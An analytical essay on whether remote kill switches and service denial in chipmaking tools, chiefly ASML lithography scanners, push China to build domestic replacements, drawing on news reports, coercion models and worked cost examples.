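# Whether Built-in Kill Switches in Chipmaking Tools Speed Up Efforts to Replace Them

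## What a tool kill switch is and why chipmakers depend on vendors

A kill switch in a chipmaking tool lets the vendor stop the machine remotely. Most public knowledge of such switches comes from one May 2024 news report about ASML, the Dutch firm that leads the market for machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. Vendors can also stop machines more slowly through service denial, which means withholding the engineers, spare parts and software updates that the machines need to keep running. Disablement means stopping installed machines by either method.

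Both methods give the vendor's government leverage over any country whose factories run on foreign machines, because it can impose or threaten a loss. This leverage may undermine itself, since a state that knows outsiders can stop its machines has a reason to build its own, and once those work, outsiders can stop few of the machines it uses. China is the obvious place to look for evidence of whether states behave this way, because it runs many foreign machines and is trying to replace them.

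### Inside a fab

A fab is a factory that makes chips by building them up in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. ASML's *Strategic report*, in its 2025 annual report, describes the cycle for one layer. Deposition tools lay down a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. Another machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography scanner projects the circuit pattern onto the resist. Baking and developing fix the pattern in place, and etching tools then use reactive gases to remove the excess material. Ion implanters may fire charged atoms into the wafer to tune its electrical properties before the leftover resist is removed. Cleaning tools wash the wafer between steps, and measurement tools check the work. The fab then repeats the cycle for the next layer. Turning a blank wafer into finished chips can take hundreds of steps and up to six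 months.

No single firm sells every tool needed to make chips. ASML makes scanners, and Nikon and Canon of Japan make less advanced ones. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan are the leading makers of deposition and etching tools. Screen, also Japanese, specialises in cleaning, KLA of the United States in measurement, and Applied Materials and its smaller American rival Axcelis sell ion implanters. When the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur (2025) pressed ASML about its sales to China, the company answered that nobody can make chips with an ASML machine alone, since a fab needs machines from several suppliers.

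That answer defended ASML's exports, but it matters for disablement too. A production line that loses any one of these steps produces nothing, so more than one government has a way to stop it. A state that wants to be safe from all of them has to replace every kind of tool. However, public reporting on kill switches covers only scanners.

### Why a scanner needs its vendor

Scanners come in two main types, named after the light they use. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print most of the layers in the world's chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes, print the finest patterns.

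Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, describe EUV tolerances that are often smaller than atoms and must be held across thousands of interdependent processes. A small drift in temperature, vibration or alignment lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. Fabs counter this drift with a feedback loop in which measurement tools examine the printed pattern, software calculates a correction for each exposure, and the scanner adjusts. ASML makes much of that software and says its machines could not print the ever-smaller features of advanced chips without it. A fab that owns its scanner may therefore still depend on the vendor's software to make working chips.

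Chipmakers also depend on vendors because tools wear out and need parts. According to ASML's *Customer support* page, the company has around 10,000 support staff and meets more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours from stores near its customers. A stopped machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in reported sales for 2025, or a quarter. *Increasing Chip Availability Through a New After-Sales Service Supply Concept at ASML* (2022) reports that better planning of spare parts and service tools cut the number of extremely long stoppages worldwide by 20%, a gain worth an estimated €1.5 billion a year to the industry. Given the size of that gain, cutting off the supply of parts should do chipmakers considerable harm.

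This dependence has limits. ASML trains its customers' engineers, and some large customers do part of the routine maintenance themselves. The company's annual report lists as a business risk that customers could do more of this work or find other firms to do it. Old machines are also durable. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of the PAS 5500 line, which dates from the early 1990s. For about ten years, though, ASML has run a programme to keep that line working until at least 2035, which has meant redesigning obsolete electronics and recovering knowledge that left with retiring engineers. Without ASML, an owner would have to do that work alone.

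### What Bloomberg reported in May 2024

Bloomberg's story, which the South African site TechCentral republished, was about Taiwan, which makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Nearly all of them come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest buyer of EUV scanners. Two people told Bloomberg that US officials had privately asked their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts what would happen to the industry if China attacked. Two others said the Dutch government had met ASML about the threat, and that ASML had reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion.

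All of these people spoke anonymously. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments did not reply. The only person quoted by name was Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman. He had told CNN in an earlier interview that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factory inoperable, but he did not mention a switch.

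ASML made the claim to officials, and people who knew of the conversation told reporters. The claim may well be accurate, but ASML was reassuring a worried government and had good reason to describe its control as firm. Nobody has described a test of that control.

How a shutoff would work is also unclear. Bloomberg's sources said the scanners need regular servicing and updates, and that ASML can force a shutoff as part of that. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) took this to mean a shutdown through the software updates required for maintenance, but noted that it was uncertain whether ASML had this power. The Register could not establish how a remote shutdown would work. ASML declined to discuss a kill switch with either outlet, but confirmed to The Register that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance.

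Neither ASML nor the Dutch government appears to have confirmed or denied the switch since. ASML came closest in June 2026, after the US commerce secretary told it that an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company also argued that a 180-tonne machine in need of constant servicing could hardly run anywhere without its knowledge. That argument concerns dependence on servicing and doesn't address remote shutdown. The Dutch trade minister said even less, writing in a letter to parliament about the accusation that the cabinet does not discuss individual companies in public (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*).

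### Why the reported switch is not aimed at Chinese fabs

Bloomberg's story is about machines in Taiwan that Chinese forces might capture. ASML has not sold EUV scanners to China, and export controls have blocked such sales since 2019. The US government suspects that one reached China anyway but has published no evidence. Unless that suspicion is correct, the reported switch could not disable any tool now running in a Chinese fab.

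A Chinese official who read the story in 2024 learned that a foreign vendor had apparently built a shutdown function into one product line and had talked to its government about using it. The story was about machines in Taiwan and gave no direct information about the scanners in China's own fabs. Anyone who argues that it drove China's equipment programme has to explain how it led officials to worry about different machines at home.

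The machines in China are mostly DUV scanners. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used them to make seven-nanometre chips by printing several patterns on the same layer, a method that Gilli and colleagues call inefficient and hard to scale. China accounted for 36.1% of ASML's sales in 2024 and 29.1% in 2025.

ASML has the kind of access to DUV scanners that a shutoff would need. Its website, as quoted by TNW, says embedded software "steers and controls" all of its lithography systems, including DUV, and DUV scanners also receive updates and visits from the vendor's engineers. But Bloomberg's sources said the remote shutoff applied only to the EUV line. No public source establishes that ASML, Nikon or Canon has put a shutdown command in a DUV scanner, or that such a command would work on a machine whose owner had disconnected it from every outside network. A cautious planner in Beijing would probably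 assume that the function exists, but that would be a guess. The evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the EUV switch, which is itself not strong.

### Three ways to cut a buyer off

People who discuss "cutting China off" often conflate three measures that work quite differently. The most familiar is an export ban, a government rule against selling new machines or parts to a buyer.

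| Measure | What it stops | How fast | Whether a stockpile protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Installed machines that contain the function | At once, if it works as reported | No; a spare machine of the same model would contain the same function |
| Service denial | Installed machines, as parts fail and calibration drifts | Quickly for EUV scanners; probably more slowly for older tools | In part; a fab can store parts, but not engineers or future updates |
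| Export ban | Purchases of new machines and parts | Gradually, as the fab tries to expand or modernise | Yes, until the stock runs out or becomes outdated |

The entries for service denial are the least certain. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV scanners soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. There is no comparable public estimate for DUV scanners, and the available evidence suggests that a determined owner can keep them running without ASML's service. *Vragen van de leden Van der Burg en Kamminga (beiden VVD)* (Van der Burg and Kamminga, 2024), a set of questions from two Dutch members of parliament to ministers in September 2024, cites a press report that at least 170 spare parts for ASML machines had entered Russia since the start of the war in Ukraine. Russia was reportedly using old ASML scanners to make chips for weapons. The shipments suggest that these scanners needed spare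 parts and that Russia could get them.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, doubts that denying service would stop Chinese fabs. According to *ASML总裁急了* (2026), a post on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), he said that teams from other brands would take over as soon as ASML stopped servicing its machines, and that ASML would lose control over equipment it had already sold. His remark deserves some skepticism because he has a large business to protect and the post is a second-hand summary. Other firms also could not take over all of the work, because Nikon and Canon know DUV optics but do not have ASML's source code.

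If a shutdown command travels through updates and service visits, as the 2024 reporting implies, a vendor that withdraws its service also loses its means of sending the command. A government therefore could not cut off maintenance first and count on being able to use the kill switch later. A fab that feared the switch could refuse updates, but it would lose some of the vendor's service by doing so.

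The legal line between an export ban and service denial is blurred because spare parts are themselves exports. In 2024 a Dutch member of parliament asked whether the government planned to let licences lapse for parts for ASML machines that Chinese firms already owned, and the trade minister at the time addressed the question in Klever (2024), *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*. US rules already limit the support that American citizens and residents may give to advanced fabs in China. A bill before Congress would go further and could require licences, which officials would normally refuse, for maintaining machines already delivered, according to Sjoerdsma (2026), *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)*.

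### The treaty setting and the three links

Disablement appeals to planners of international AI agreements because it might deter breakout, which means leaving an agreement and quickly building the capability it forbade. Suppose a treaty limits the production of AI chips and each member declares its fabs. A member could later leave and switch those fabs to AI chips, and inspectors might see it happening but could not stop it. If another government could halt the fabs' machines within days, the member would gain much less by leaving, which might be enough to deter it. The shutdown would have to be fast, because a scanner that ran for a year without its vendor would give the departing state a year's worth of chips. The threat also works only while the fabs rely on foreign tools, and a state thinking of leaving could replace them first.

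The worry that a known kill switch will lose its power by speeding up efforts to replace the tools depends on three claims all being true.

For a kill switch to speed up replacement, the state must learn of it, believe it is real, and then put more money and talent into domestic tools than it would have otherwise. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because a state already facing export bans has strong reasons to build its own machines whether or not the foreign ones contain a switch.

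Money does not guarantee that efforts to replace these tools will produce working ones. Gilli and colleagues argue that even having an EUV scanner would not give someone the experience of integrating its systems, the relationships with suppliers or the ability to maintain it. ASML buys from about 5,100 suppliers and relies on a single one, Carl Zeiss SMT, for its optics.

Finally, domestic tools that work still have to reduce the leverage of the foreign vendors' governments. A fab that replaces its foreign etchers and cleaning machines but keeps its foreign scanners is about as easy to stop as before. A country's localisation rate, the share of its chipmaking equipment that is domestic, can therefore climb for years while those governments lose very little of their power to shut down its fabs.

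## The case that a known kill switch speeds up replacement

ASML's executives have argued since at least January 2023 that pressure makes China build its own machines. In a Bloomberg interview that month, which The Edge Malaysia carried, then chief executive Peter Wennink said Chinese chipmakers want foreign machines because they have to compete with global rivals. "If they cannot get those machines, they will develop them themselves," he said. He thought this would take time but that they would eventually succeed, and that more pressure would make them try harder.

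His successor, Christophe Fouquet, repeated the warning in May 2026. A month earlier, members of the US Congress had introduced the MATCH Act, a bill that could stop ASML from selling and servicing its better DUV scanners in China. Sterling reported in *ASML CEO sees tight supply in booming chip market* that Fouquet asked how long someone stuck in a desert without food would take to plant a garden, and added, "It's a matter of survival." On 14 October the finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang (2026) in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. He added that it might lead China to illegally copy Western technology faster, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026). The bill was still a proposal in early December, according to People's Daily Online's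 *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

ASML has a commercial interest in this argument. It expects about €9 billion of sales in China in 2026, a fifth of its revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) suggests the bill could put most of that at risk. John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, thinks Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out of the market whatever Washington does. Even *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026), an approving report of Fouquet's remark in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an economist who says China will reach self-reliance "with or without external blockades".

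I wouldn't be fair to dismiss the warnings as lobbying, though.

ASML gains nothing with its investors by predicting that a rival will succeed. Its shares fell by about 10% in two days in July 2026 when reports appeared of a Chinese-made immersion DUV scanner, the more capable kind of DUV machine, as Sterling reported in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, makes the same argument from outside the company. She told Reuters that American controls had "created a business case for Chinese lithography" and that Chinese firms already doubt they can rely on Dutch technology in the long run.

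All of these people were talking about export controls, and none mentioned a kill switch. Sterling comes closest, writing that Chinese chipmakers may accept a weaker domestic machine if the alternative is a foreign one whose sale or servicing Washington could later block. Supporters of the argument have to rely on economics to extend it from bans and service denial to a kill switch.

### Why dependence invites demands

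A known kill switch exposes a chipmaker to what economists call the hold-up problem. Before buying a foreign scanner, the chipmaker can refuse bad terms and look elsewhere. Once it has built a fab around the scanner, it cannot recover what it spent, and most of the fab's value depends on the scanner running. Anyone who can stop the scanner can then demand payment for leaving it on. A buyer who foresees this has a reason to reduce its dependence before it spends the money, even if the substitute is worse.

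In ordinary trade, contracts and the seller's reputation limit such demands. They offer less protection when the demand comes from the seller's government, which can order the seller to break a contract. Beijing seems to take this risk seriously. According to IO+, it adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

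A kill switch would make the threat easier to use because it would work much faster than an export ban. The vendor could presumably also turn the machines back on once the buyer gave in, which makes a shutdown a better bargaining tool than permanent damage.

### A precedent from between the world wars

The historian Nicholas Mulder describes a similar effect in *The Economic Weapon* (2022). After the Allies blockaded Germany in the First World War, the League of Nations relied on the threat of economic sanctions to deter aggression. Mulder argues that this threat also pushed the states that feared it towards self-sufficiency. When the League sanctioned Italy in 1935 for invading Ethiopia, Germany and Japan saw more clearly what might happen to them. Germany's Four Year Plan of 1936 put large sums into synthetic fuel and rubber.

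There are other explanations for Germany's drive for self-sufficiency. Germany was already controlling imports and rationing foreign currency in 1934, before the sanctions on Italy. Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) puts great weight on rearmament and the shortage of foreign currency in explaining Nazi economic policy. Hitler also wanted a war of conquest, and a government planning one would have sought self-sufficiency whatever the League did. So the precedent makes it plausible that fear of a cut-off adds to a drive for self-sufficiency, but it is hard to say how much it added in Germany. Despite all that spending, Germany still depended on imported oil and iron ore when war came.

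### The Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) turns the hold-up argument into a model of the world economy. One dominant country (the "hegemon") sells an input that foreign firms use alongside a domestic substitute. Foreign governments move first, setting taxes and subsidies for their own firms. The hegemon then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer, under which the firm must pay or change what it buys to avoid losing the input. Firms accept or refuse, then produce.

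Leaving aside demands about what a firm buys, it accepts if

V − T ≥ V₀

where V is its profit with the hegemon's input, T is the payment the hegemon demands and V₀ is its profit without the input. The most that the hegemon can take is V − V₀, and this gap is its power.

A hypothetical example shows why this gives a government a reason to act early. Suppose a country's fabs earn 100 with foreign tools and would earn 30 with domestic ones. A hegemon that can cut them off can demand up to 70, leaving them with 30. If the government improves domestic tools until fabs could earn 60 with them, the hegemon can demand at most 40. The improvement is worth 30 to the country even if its fabs keep using foreign tools. Without the threat, the fabs would keep their 100 either way, so the better domestic tools would be worth nothing to them.

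Clayton and colleagues use "anti-coercion policy" to mean measures that a government takes in advance to change what the hegemon will later demand, such as subsidising the home substitute or restricting the use of the foreign input. Their main example is financial services, where a payment system becomes more useful as more firms join it, so every firm that uses the hegemon's system makes the home system less useful. In the simplest version of the model, governments ban the hegemon's service completely and subsidise their own. The paper treats this as an extreme case. In the general model, governments still favour the home substitute but need not ban the foreign input completely.

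The 2024 version of *A theory of economic coercion and fragmentation* gives the example of Russia, which built its own financial messaging system after Western sanctions in 2014. That system may have reduced the harm when some Russian banks later lost access to SWIFT, the international system. Both versions of the paper describe such alternatives as inefficient, and a country that builds one gives up some of the gains from trade.

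The result depends on the home substitute improving with use, or on prices responding to what the government does. If neither happened, the government could not raise V₀, and the best policy in the model would be to do nothing. Lithography probably meets the first condition. ASML pulled ahead of Nikon and Canon through two decades of steady improvements to its machines' yield and speed, and a Chinese toolmaker would need customers to make similar progress. The model also assumes that a country cannot build an alternative quickly enough once the hegemon has cut it off, which seems at least as true of scanners as of payment systems.

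A more doubtful assumption is that the hegemon takes everything it can. A government that kept a kill switch only for an invasion or a broken treaty would demand nothing in normal years, so its customers would have less to gain from replacing their tools. Clayton and colleagues study a version in which the hegemon commits in advance to take only a fixed share of each firm's profit. If it takes 10 of the 100 in the example above, the fabs keep 90, far more than they could earn with domestic tools. Foreign governments still discourage use of the hegemon's input, but much less than before. If the share is small enough, both sides do better than without the commitment, because a hegemon without this limit drives its customers away and collects nothing.

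The commitment has to be believable. Clayton and colleagues suggest that China under Xi and the United States under Trump have become less committed to the old international rules, and that other countries are spending more on economic security as a result. For a kill switch, a believable commitment would probably need binding rules on who may order a shutdown and when, and no such rules are publicly known for the reported EUV switch.

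### Why the first domestic machines matter most

Leverage in the model does not rise in proportion to market share. It rises slowly while the hegemon supplies a modest part of an input and very steeply as it approaches all of it. Losing the hegemon's goods multiplies the price of a country's basket of foreign inputs by

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

where ω is the hegemon's share of that basket and σ measures how easily one country's goods replace another's. Suppose σ is 2, close to the 1.78 that Clayton and colleagues use for financial services. Losing a hegemon that supplies 80% of the basket then raises its price fivefold. At 90% the price rises tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold.

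The idea that concentrated trade creates dependence is much older than the formula. The paper traces it to the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1945 that small trading countries should avoid doing too much of their trade with any one great power.

All the leading foreign scanner makers are in the Netherlands or Japan, both of which the paper counts in its US-led coalition. If that coalition acted together, a Chinese chipmaker could buy only domestic scanners. Under the paper's fuller formula, the damage would then depend on the logarithm of the domestic share of spending. Each doubling of that share removes the same amount of leverage, so going from 2% to 4% helps as much as going from 25% to 50%. This holds only if domestic machines can replace foreign ones reasonably well. Buying more domestic scanners gives a fab little protection if they cannot print the layers it needs.

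Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could become much more secure by diversifying modestly at a few chokepoints. They also warn that a hegemon that overuses its power may provoke such diversification. A state that fears a shutdown therefore has a reason to hurry, because its first useful domestic scanners would reduce the threat more than later ones.

However, the paper gives no estimate for chip tools. Its calculations, based mostly on 2019 data, put all goods and non-financial services into one group. It also finds that large countries with a lot of domestic production are less exposed than small ones, which suggests some caution in applying its results to China. Diversifying at one chokepoint is also of limited help when a fab has several.

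### Who receives the threat

A Chinese fab with a Dutch scanner has to worry about the US government as well as the Dutch one. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) opens with this example. If Washington wants to keep advanced lithography tools out of China, it can pressure ASML directly or press the Dutch government to impose export controls.

Their model compares these two approaches in a small country with two industries. One industry cannot operate without the hegemon's input, while the other can also use a rival technology, which improves as more firms adopt it. If the hegemon threatens firms one by one, each firm that gives up the rival technology makes it less attractive to the rest, so the next firm is easier to coerce. Firms ignore this effect when deciding, but a government would take it into account, which makes it harder to coerce in this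 respect. However, threatening the government lets the hegemon use its hold over one industry to change what happens in the other. Coercing firms works better when the rival technology benefits greatly from wide use, and coercing the government works better when the hegemon particularly dislikes that technology.

A kill switch would suit the firm-by-firm approach, because a vendor could in principle stop one fab's machines and leave its neighbour's running. A fab might then agree to stop buying Chinese tools in exchange for keeping its scanners on. That would protect its own output, but Chinese toolmakers would lose a customer they needed to improve their machines, and every other Chinese fab would become a little more dependent on foreign tools. The state therefore has a stronger reason than any single fab to pay for replacement. The paper does not show that a state would do so, since it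 assumes a government that takes no precautions.

### What a stockpile cannot insure against

Most of the argument so far applies to export bans as well as to switches. But while Chinese firms have stockpiled machines to protect themselves against bans, a stockpile gives no protection against a switch if the spare machines contain the same one. The buyer needs machines that the foreign government cannot disable remotely.

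A worked example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose being cut off costs a country 100. A stockpile costs 5 and removes 70% of the loss from a ban but none of the loss from a shutdown. A domestic tool programme costs 8 and removes 80% of the loss from either. The chance of a ban is 20%. The table shows each option's total expected cost, first with no risk of a shutdown and then with a separate 10% chance of one.

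| Precaution | Up-front cost | Expected loss from a ban | Expected loss from a shutdown | Total with no shutdown risk | Total with a 10% shutdown risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Stockpile | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Domestic programme | 8 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Both | 13 | 1.2 | 2 | 14.2 | 16.2 |

The last row assumes that the domestic programme removes 80% of the losses from a ban that remain after stockpiling. With no risk of a shutdown, the stockpile is the cheapest choice. With a 10% risk, the domestic programme is the cheapest by a wide margin. If p is the chance of a shutdown, the stockpile costs 11 + 100p and the programme costs 12 + 20p, so the programme becomes cheaper once p exceeds 1.25%.

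That threshold is low enough that a rumour might meet it. In May 2024, when a lawmaker asked about the reported ASML switch, Taiwan's technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, said that people could remotely shut off smart machines connected to the internet, including chip tools. *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (Bloomberg News, 2024) does not report that he limited this to EUV scanners. An official in Beijing who read his answer could reasonably have put the risk to China's DUV machines above 1%.

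But the threshold is low partly because the stockpile in the example is only slightly cheaper before counting the risk of a shutdown. If the domestic programme cost 20 instead of 8, the chance of a shutdown would have to pass 16.25% before the programme became the better choice. The example also has the programme working immediately, when in reality the country would stay exposed for years while it developed the tools, and might never get them to work.

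Service denial has the same effect, but a weaker one, because stored parts help for a while. If a stockpile removed 35% of the loss from service denial, the choice would flip at about 2.2%.

Instead of replacing their machines, buyers might also disconnect them from outside networks or unlock them. If that cost 1 and removed 90% of the loss from a shutdown, the stockpile's total would fall to 13, making it the better option again. However, a fab that did this might lose the vendor's updates and service.

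The result depends even more on the chance of a ban. If a ban is only 10% likely, the chance of a shutdown has to pass 2.5% to change the decision. Once a ban is more than 30% likely, the domestic programme is cheaper than the stockpile even with no risk of a shutdown. A state that already thinks a ban is that likely would choose to build its own machines whether or not it knew about a kill switch.

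## The case that it adds little to the effect of export bans

A state that expects to lose access to foreign machines already has enough reason to build its own, so a kill switch in those machines might change very little. Suppose that in the worked example the chance of a ban is 50% instead of 20%, and nobody knows of a switch. Stockpiling then costs 20 (5 up front plus an expected loss of 15), while a domestic tool programme costs 18 (8 plus 10), so the state would prefer to build its own tools even without knowing of a switch.

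Doing both is even cheaper, with a total cost of 16. A 10% chance of a shutdown raises that total to 18, but it also raises the cost of every alternative, so doing both is still the cheapest choice. The table shows the cheapest choice and its total cost at three probabilities of a ban.

| Chance of a ban | Cheapest with no kill switch | Cheapest with a 10% chance of a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Do nothing (5) | Domestic programme (11) |
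| 20% | Stockpile (11) | Domestic programme (14) |
| 50% | Programme and stockpile (16) | Programme and stockpile (18) |

The switch changes the decision only in the first two rows, so its extra effect should be largest for buyers who are not yet under heavy controls. China is already under heavy controls, so it is a poor place to look for this effect.

The table treats the programme as all or nothing, but a real government also decides how much to spend on it. The benefit of better domestic tools depends on the total loss the government expects, which in the example is 100 × (b + p), where b is the chance of a ban and p the chance of a shutdown. Raising p from zero to 10% triples that loss if b is 5%, but increases it by only a fifth if b is 50%.

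Even a fifth would draw a response from a government that could easily expand its programme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own innovation, which suggests that the degree of pressure matters as well as its presence. The claim that a switch adds almost nothing therefore also depends on the programme having little room left to grow.

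### What drives the programme already

Analysts disagree about why China is trying to replace foreign chipmaking tools. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts industrial ambition first. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (late 2024), he points out that China had set targets for replacing these tools before the modern export controls began. He thinks no change in American policy would persuade Beijing to give up that aim. A senior US official put it more bluntly in CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, saying that "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven" even before the sweeping American controls of October 2022.

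Others give the controls more of the credit. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell write in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls "clearly accelerated" a drive that was already under way. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* also credits them with prompting an "all-out, government-backed effort". In *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion*, Chen (2026) attributes the toolmakers' growth to AI investment and new memory-chip capacity as well as import replacement.

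None of these analysts names kill switches as a reason for China to build a separate supply chain. Sastry, Heim and colleagues discuss remote kill switches for computing hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but they list them as a security risk. They say restrictions on AI chips might push China towards a separate supply chain, because they think the restrictions create "even stronger economic incentives" to build one. This is only weak evidence that kill switches add little to the effect of export bans, since Sastry and colleagues wrote three months before Bloomberg's story about ASML, and the others were studying export controls.

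The three explanations also support the redundancy argument to different degrees. If ambition or market demand drives the programme, foreign threats matter little, including a kill switch. But if export controls drive it, China responds strongly to the fear of a cut-off, and a switch would add to that fear. The switch would then be redundant only if more fear could not speed up the programme any further.

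The official's remark also suited a government imposing new controls, since they would provoke no extra effort if China was already trying as hard as it could. ASML has the opposite interest when it warns that pressure will speed China up.

### Service denial already exposes the buyer

A fab that runs complex foreign tools is vulnerable even if no vendor installed a shutdown command. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs to maintain and calibrate tools and swap parts. It says some experts think China's advanced lithography and etching tools would all stop working within a year without this help. *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, says advanced equipment usually needs servicing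 at least every six months.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, testified to Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that without ASML's servicing, China "likely could not continue to operate" DUV scanners.

Officials in Beijing also have much better evidence for this threat than for a kill switch. According to McGuire, American companies have already stopped all on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs. The MATCH Act would cut off ASML's help too, and IO+ reports that more than 300 of the company's DUV machines are thought to be running in China. The bill may not pass in that form, and the Dutch government has called its reach unacceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). But its text is public, whereas the reports of a kill switch come from anonymous sources describing machines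 that ASML has not sold to China.

The worked example shows how service denial can make a switch redundant. Suppose the chance of a ban is again 20%, and there is also a 10% chance of service denial. As before, a stockpile removes 35% of the loss from service denial and a domestic programme removes 80%. Stockpiling then costs 17.5 in total and the programme costs 14, so the state chooses to build. If the vendor could instead stop the machines at once, stockpiling would cost 21 and the programme would still cost 14, so the state would make the same choice.

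The argument that service denial makes a kill switch redundant assumes that service denial works, and ChinaTalk gives reasons to doubt this. The vendors' field engineers in China are mostly Chinese, hired locally or through subcontractors, and would still be there if the vendors left. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply replacement light sources for scanners, and unauthorised sellers already trade widely in tool parts. ASML's chief executive has similarly predicted that other teams would take over the work. If these predictions are right, a working switch would add a serious new threat, because it could stop a machine that local engineers were able to maintain.

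A kill switch also cuts off a fab faster than an export ban does. A fab that has a year before its tools fail can train people, find parts and finish the chips it most needs. The difference in speed matters a great deal to a government trying to deter breakout, but probably less to a state deciding whether to build its own tools, since that state wants protection from a slow cut-off too.

### The argument from limits on effort

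More money speeds up a programme while good projects lack funding and engineers are free to work on them. After that, toolmakers mostly bid against each other for the same people. Some of the work also happens in rounds, each of which must finish before the next can start. A toolmaker builds a machine, a fab runs wafers through it, engineers trace the defects, and the toolmaker changes the design. A frightened government can pay several teams to try at once, but this does little to shorten each round.

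China may have been near this limit for years. Scholars cited in CSIS's 2023 study concluded that a 2020 policy document from China's State Council "essentially advocated unlimited support for semiconductor projects". NPR (2025) put the government's spending on a self-sufficient chip industry at more than $200 billion.

To look for a limit to China's effort, Allen collected research spending from the accounts of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Spending grew very rapidly from 2015 but somewhat more slowly after 2021, even as the controls tightened. Allen suggests that by 2022 China's interest, and its ability to use more investment, may have been "already nearly maxed out", while the new rules made foreign help harder to get. Or fabs may have been stockpiling so many foreign tools that they temporarily ordered fewer domestic ones. He does not think the data can settle the matter.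 The figures also exclude Huawei's equipment subsidiaries and the scanner maker Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment, two of the most important players in Chinese lithography.

Lithography gives the argument its best support. Few tools have attracted more foreign pressure, yet Chinese firms supply only around 18% of the domestic market and no EUV machines, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. China has reportedly built an EUV prototype, but the Center for a New American Security's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) notes that the prototype would not be commercially viable before 2030. By contrast, China came to dominate the market for solar-cell manufacturing equipment, which faced no American export controls. Allen cites an analysis by Bernstein Research in which market conditions and technical difficulty predicted China's progress in each part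 of the chip industry better than controls did.

However, fabs could buy more domestic tools even if toolmakers could not develop them any faster. Shivakumar and colleagues report that domestic tools held only about 10–15% of China's market before the controls tightened, despite years of state support, because few customers wanted them. The share then rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, after the period when Allen thought effort was nearly at its maximum. Some of that rise may have come from earlier research, but it also suggests that many fabs could have bought more Chinese tools before and chose not to.

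Fear of a kill switch would mainly affect buyers who can still choose between foreign and Chinese tools. A fab manager who worries about a remote shutdown might accept a slower Chinese etcher. But the Chinese government has reportedly told companies to buy domestic equipment even when it is less advanced, so this fear can now change fewer purchases.

Extra fear probably speeds up replacement most for tools that already have working substitutes. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act could hasten the use of Chinese etching and deposition tools, which are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, but ASML's scanners have no comparable substitute.

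Limits on how much effort China can add make it unlikely that news of a kill switch would speed up the development of a good domestic scanner by much in the next year or two. The argument is weaker for the following decade because these limits are temporary. China can train more engineers, and over ten years a government that stays frightened may accomplish more than one that relaxes.

### Buyers under less pressure

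A kill switch might not change the behaviour of a state already under pressure from export bans, because the switch would be redundant. This argument applies much less to friendly or neutral buyers, who face no ban.

Such buyers may still do nothing. The table gives every buyer a 10% chance of a shutdown, but a country that is unlikely to face a ban is usually unlikely to face a shutdown either. With a 5% chance of a ban, a domestic programme becomes the cheapest choice only once the chance of a shutdown exceeds 5%, and a close ally of the vendor's government would probably estimate a far lower chance. With a 20% chance of a ban, the threshold falls to 1.25%. The buyers most likely to react are therefore those with enough reason to worry but no settled plan to replace their tools.

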